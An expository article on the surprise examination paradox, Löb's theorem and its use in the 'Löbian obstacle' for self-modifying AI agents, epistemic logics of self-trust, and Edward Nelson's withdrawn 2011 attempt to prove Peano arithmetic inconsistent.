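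The computer scientist William Gasarch was similarly cautious about the resolution when the paper came out. In *Interesting Math related to the Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (2011), he welcomed the new proof as exactly the kind of mathematics he had hoped to find in the puzzle. He thought "surprise" was ill defined. He found Kritchman and Raz's view much more interesting than his own, but added that this does not make it correct, and that it is unclear what resolving a paradox means. He also recommended a post by Sam Alexander that explains parts of the paper, and Chow's bibliography lists a 2011 letter in response by S. Alexander in the *Notices*. The first commenter on Gasarch's post suggested applying the idea to knowledge instead of proof, by denying that infallible knowers know they are infallible.

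Whether real students are surprised probably doesn't depend on what they can prove. An exam surprises them when it comes on a day when they did not expect it, and expectation comes in degrees. In *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, Kim and Vasudevan define accepting the announcement as expecting the exam to fall on a day when one will not expect it. A student can sometimes do this without contradiction, as long as expecting something does not require being certain of it.

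In an unpublished calculation that Chow reports, Karl Narveson worked out how a teacher should choose the day of the quiz if surprise is a matter of probability. A quiz is more surprising the less likely it was to be that day, given that there had been none earlier that week. To maximize the expected surprise, the teacher should choose Monday to Thursday with probabilities of about 16%, 17%, 17% and 18%, and Friday with probability 32%. A Friday quiz is no surprise by Thursday night, but the large chance of one keeps the students uncertain on every earlier day.

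## Löb's theorem and the limits of self-trust

Con(T) is a modest claim, because it rules out only a proof of 0 = 1. Someone who relies on T normally believes something stronger, that whatever T proves is true. T can express this belief one sentence at a time, as

Pr_T(A) → A.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if T proves Pr_T(A) → A, then T proves A. The implication is then trivial, because T proves its conclusion. So if T cannot prove A, it also cannot prove that a proof of A would be reliable.

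Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, according to the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Henkin asked whether T proves H, a counterpart of Gödel's G that is equivalent to "H *has* a proof in T". Löb's theorem shows that it does, because T proves Pr_T(H) → H by the choice of H.

### From the second incompleteness theorem to Löb's theorem

Suppose T proves Pr_T(A) → A, and let T′ be the theory T with "not A" as an extra axiom.

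1. T′ proves "not A", so it also proves that T has no proof of A.
2. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove A, because deriving a contradiction from "not A" is a way of proving A. T can prove this fact about proofs. So T′ proves "if T has no proof of A, then Con(T′)".
3. From steps 1 and 2, T′ proves Con(T′).
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent. As in step 2, it follows that T proves A.

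Logicians disagree about who found this derivation. Koskensilta (2012) had always associated it with Georg Kreisel, as Torkel Franzén did, but notes in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2* that George Boolos and Craig Smoryński credit Saul Kripke, who had it by 1967.

Conversely, the second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let A be 0 = 1. Since T disproves 0 = 1, the sentence Pr_T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then it proves 0 = 1.

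Kritchman and Raz's proof therefore gives Löb's theorem with only these few extra lines. The elimination must use T′ instead of T, with a Chaitin bound L that works for T′. The proof checker for T′ contains the sentence A, so a long A may require a larger L, but this is not a problem because A is fixed from the start. The proof also avoids the self-referential sentence in Löb's own proof, which is equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then A". That sentence is modelled on Curry's paradox, in which "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists.

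Löb's theorem says that if T proves Pr_T(A) → A, then T proves A. It is easy to misread as the claim that (Pr_T(A) → A) → A is always true, which would make every sentence without a proof true, including 2 = 1. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an early blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a puzzle of this misreading. If T is consistent, the sentence "if T proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1" is true, but T cannot prove it, so the theorem does not apply. The elimination of values of m stops after one round for a similar reason.

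### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky also remarked in that post that Löb's theorem might cause trouble for AI systems that modify themselves. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff developed the idea in a paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their important properties. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Consider an agent that takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. But it needs to conclude that the action *is* safe, and for this it needs

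Pr_T("the action is safe") → the action is safe

for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The agent would have to settle all of the successor's decisions in advance, and then it would have little reason to build a successor.

The agent can still accept a particular result from its successor by checking the proof, without having to trust the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, emphasises that delegation is different, because the agent must affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. An agent that wants to rewrite its own code has the same problem, since it cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses now.

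A proof in T of T's own soundness would not be good evidence that T is sound, because an inconsistent theory also proves that all its theorems are true. The obstacle matters because, under its rule, the agent cannot act without a proof, however good its other reasons for trusting T are.

An agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. ZFC proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so an agent that uses ZFC can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic. But that successor can't approve another one like itself, and the available mathematics shrinks with each generation. However, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive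 power.

Another idea is to add the missing trust as an axiom. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) first let their agents assume that future versions with the same proof system reason correctly, then show that this axiom is too powerful. By Löb's theorem, a theory with the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true" proves every sentence.

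Paul Christiano tried replacing proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from March 2013, describes a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies in that range, but not necessarily of the exact value. The post gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". A reasoner who knew its exact probability for this statement would contradict itself, whether the figure was 29% or 30%. Christiano's system assigns a probability extremely close to 30% and is unsure whether that probability is slightly above or below 30%.

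This small uncertainty blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem. That proof relies on D2, by which a proof of A gives a proof that A has a proof. In the probabilistic version of D2, the system loses a little precision about its own probability. This loss can be arbitrarily small but not zero. A natural probabilistic version of Löb's theorem also fails. The system can assign probability 1 to the statement "if I give 0 = 1 a probability above 1/2, then 0 = 1" while giving 0 = 1 a probability of 0.

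According to the post, this did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Christiano and colleagues had proved that suitable probabilities exist, but had no way to compute them and had not worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. They sketch preservation results for agents that maximise expected utility.

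Such an agent needs the same kind of premise that T needs in each round of the elimination, a guarantee about all of its own proofs. This connection to the 2010 paper is purely logical. Kritchman and Raz do not discuss AI, and the puzzle about successors starts from Löb's theorem without using their proof.

### Knowing that knowledge is true

The first commenter on Gasarch's *Interesting Math related to the Unexpected Hanging Paradox* expresses the suggestion about knowledge in symbols. Let K(φ) mean that a certain person knows φ. What people know is true, so K(φ) → φ holds for every φ. The commenter accepts this but rejects K(K(φ) → φ), the claim that the person *knows* it. On this view, the person resembles a theory that proves only true statements but cannot prove that it does.

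If "the students know" replaces "T + S proves" in Kritchman and Raz's revised announcement, the students must know that their knowledge is consistent in order to rule out Friday. They would normally reason that 0 = 1 is false and that nobody can know a falsehood, so they do not know 0 = 1. But this reasoning uses K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which on the commenter's view is true but unknown to them. They therefore cannot rule out Friday, and the elimination doesn't start.

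The commenter thought that many other paradoxes would dissolve in the same way. The Knower paradox, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents formally, fits this pattern. It uses a sentence G equivalent to "I do not know G". If I knew G, it would be true, and then I would not know it. So I do not know G, which means that G is true. But I have just proved G, so it seems that I know it after all. The proof assumed K(G) → G. If I don't know that assumption, the proof does not give me knowledge of G, and the contradiction disappears.

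It is hard to accept that a person who understands the word "know" cannot know that nobody knows anything false, because that principle is about as obvious as any about knowledge. There is a good reason to accept such a limit for T, since a proof is a definite object and Gödel's theorem shows what T cannot prove. The main support for the corresponding claim about people is that it avoids the paradoxes.

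Switching from knowledge to belief doesn't remove the difficulty. The course notes consider everything that follows in Peano arithmetic from a person's mathematical beliefs, assuming that a program can decide which sentences the person believes and that these beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the person believes that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from their mathematical beliefs, then it does follow, which contradicts the assumption of consistency. Yet nearly everyone would say they believe that it does not follow. The result requires a formula that correctly describes the person's beliefs, so one possible reply is that people do not have such a complete picture of what they believe.

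*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. For example, the belief logic KD45 has an axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction, and a rule that the agent believes every theorem. The agent therefore believes that its beliefs are consistent, and by Löb's argument it comes to believe a contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this problem and still give a recognisable account of human-like knowledge and belief.

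### Nelson's attempt to refute arithmetic

A theory can prove a good deal about its own reliability case by case. For each number d, Peano arithmetic proves that no proof whose formulas have at most d quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists") ends in a contradiction, but it does not prove the single statement that covers every d. Nelson learned an argument based on this fact from Simon Kochen and used it against the usual justification of induction. In 2011 he tried to combine such case-by-case consistency results with the Kritchman–Raz proof to show that arithmetic is inconsistent.

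Nelson had tried for 25 years to show that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. He thought that mathematicians could justify induction only by imagining the endless process of counting as complete. In September 2011 he announced a proof, and Baez (2011) brought it to a wider audience in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*. Baez bet that the proof contained a mistake but thought Nelson would achieve "eternal glory" if it was correct.

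Nelson worked with a weak arithmetic, here called Q*. It cannot prove its own consistency, but he argued that it can rule out contradictions among proofs with bounded rank and level, two measures of complexity. Each round of the Kritchman–Raz proof produces only proofs of a definite rank and level. Nelson therefore hoped to replace Con(T) in each round with the consistency of a fragment of Q* limited to proofs within suitable bounds. If Q* could prove everything each round needed, the elimination could be completed and would produce an actual contradiction.

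Terence Tao replied the same day that the plan overlooks how L depends on the theory. L must exceed the length of Chaitin's program, including its proof checker. A checker for a fragment must contain the fragment's limits so that it can reject proofs that exceed them. It can therefore be much longer than a checker for all of Q*, even though the fragment has fewer proofs.

Chaitin's argument can still work in the early rounds, because a short program can describe a small limit. But the elimination has more than 2^L rounds, and the limits change as it goes on. There are too few short programs to describe so many different limits, so some have complexity above L. A checker that contains one of these is too long for Chaitin's argument to work. The same kind of counting gives m ≥ 1 at the start of the Kritchman–Raz proof.

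In the earlier numerical example, L was 5,014 and the checker with its overhead took 5,000 bits. Suppose a limit rises by one in each round. Late in the elimination, the limit is about 5,000 bits long, and most numbers of that length can't be described in many fewer bits. The search program is then about 10,000 bits long. If it prints a number z, that shows only that K(z) is at most about 10,000, which doesn't contradict "K(z) > 5,014". Raising L doesn't help, because it also increases the number of rounds.

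Nelson answered that he was using the checker for the whole of Q*, so L stayed fixed. He also pointed out that the proofs in the Kritchman–Raz argument all have a specific rank and level. Tao replied that this is true of the proofs the elimination produces, but not of the proofs that Chaitin's program might find. Suppose m = 1. The elimination gives a proof of "K(x) > L" within the limits, for some number x. The program stops at the first proof of this form it finds, which may be about a different number z and may go far beyond the limits. The program is short, so there is a simple proof that K(z) ≤ L. But the proof that K(z) > L may lie outside the fragment, so the fragment's consistency does not rule out a contradiction between the two proofs. Ruling it out requires the consistency of all of Q*, which Q* cannot prove.

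Nelson accepted this on 1 October, writing to Tao, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong." Nelson (2011) reported in *inconsistency of P*, his notice to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, that Daniel Tausk had found the error independently. He described the error as the possibility that Chaitin's program finds a shorter proof of high complexity, "with no control over how high". He withdrew the claim but added that the consistency of Peano arithmetic remained an open problem. Nearly all mathematicians would disagree. Gerhard Gentzen had proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a form of induction that goes beyond it, but Nelson did not accept such methods.

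He went back to work the next day. By March 2013 he thought he had repaired the argument, and a new draft of *Elements* set out the plan in 17 steps. Its main new idea was a consistency result whose bounds depend on the rank and level of a proof but not on its length. He also changed Chaitin's program to search only for proofs within fixed limits.

Sam Buss and Tao examined this version in an afterword to *Elements*, published in 2015 after Nelson's death. They found the first round of the elimination sound but the later rounds unclear. The program seems to need the number of the current round, which may be too complex to fit into a program of the allowed length. The only alternative they could think of was for the program to compute that number by finding the proof from the previous round and then waiting until enough numbers turned out to have short programs. But this seems to require assuming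 that the theory is consistent. They acknowledged that Nelson might have had another argument in mind, and noted that he was apparently aware of the problem. They believed that Peano arithmetic is consistent and did not expect anyone to complete the project as he had planned it.

Buss and Tao still thought two parts of Nelson's work were worth keeping. One was the use of the surprise examination and Kolmogorov complexity on weak theories, which might help show that some fragments of arithmetic are strictly stronger than others. The other was his system for checking proofs. He had intended to produce a contradiction, line by line, for a computer to verify. He wrote his proofs in a compact notation inside an ordinary mathematical document, and a program called *qea* checked them and expanded them into a form people could read.
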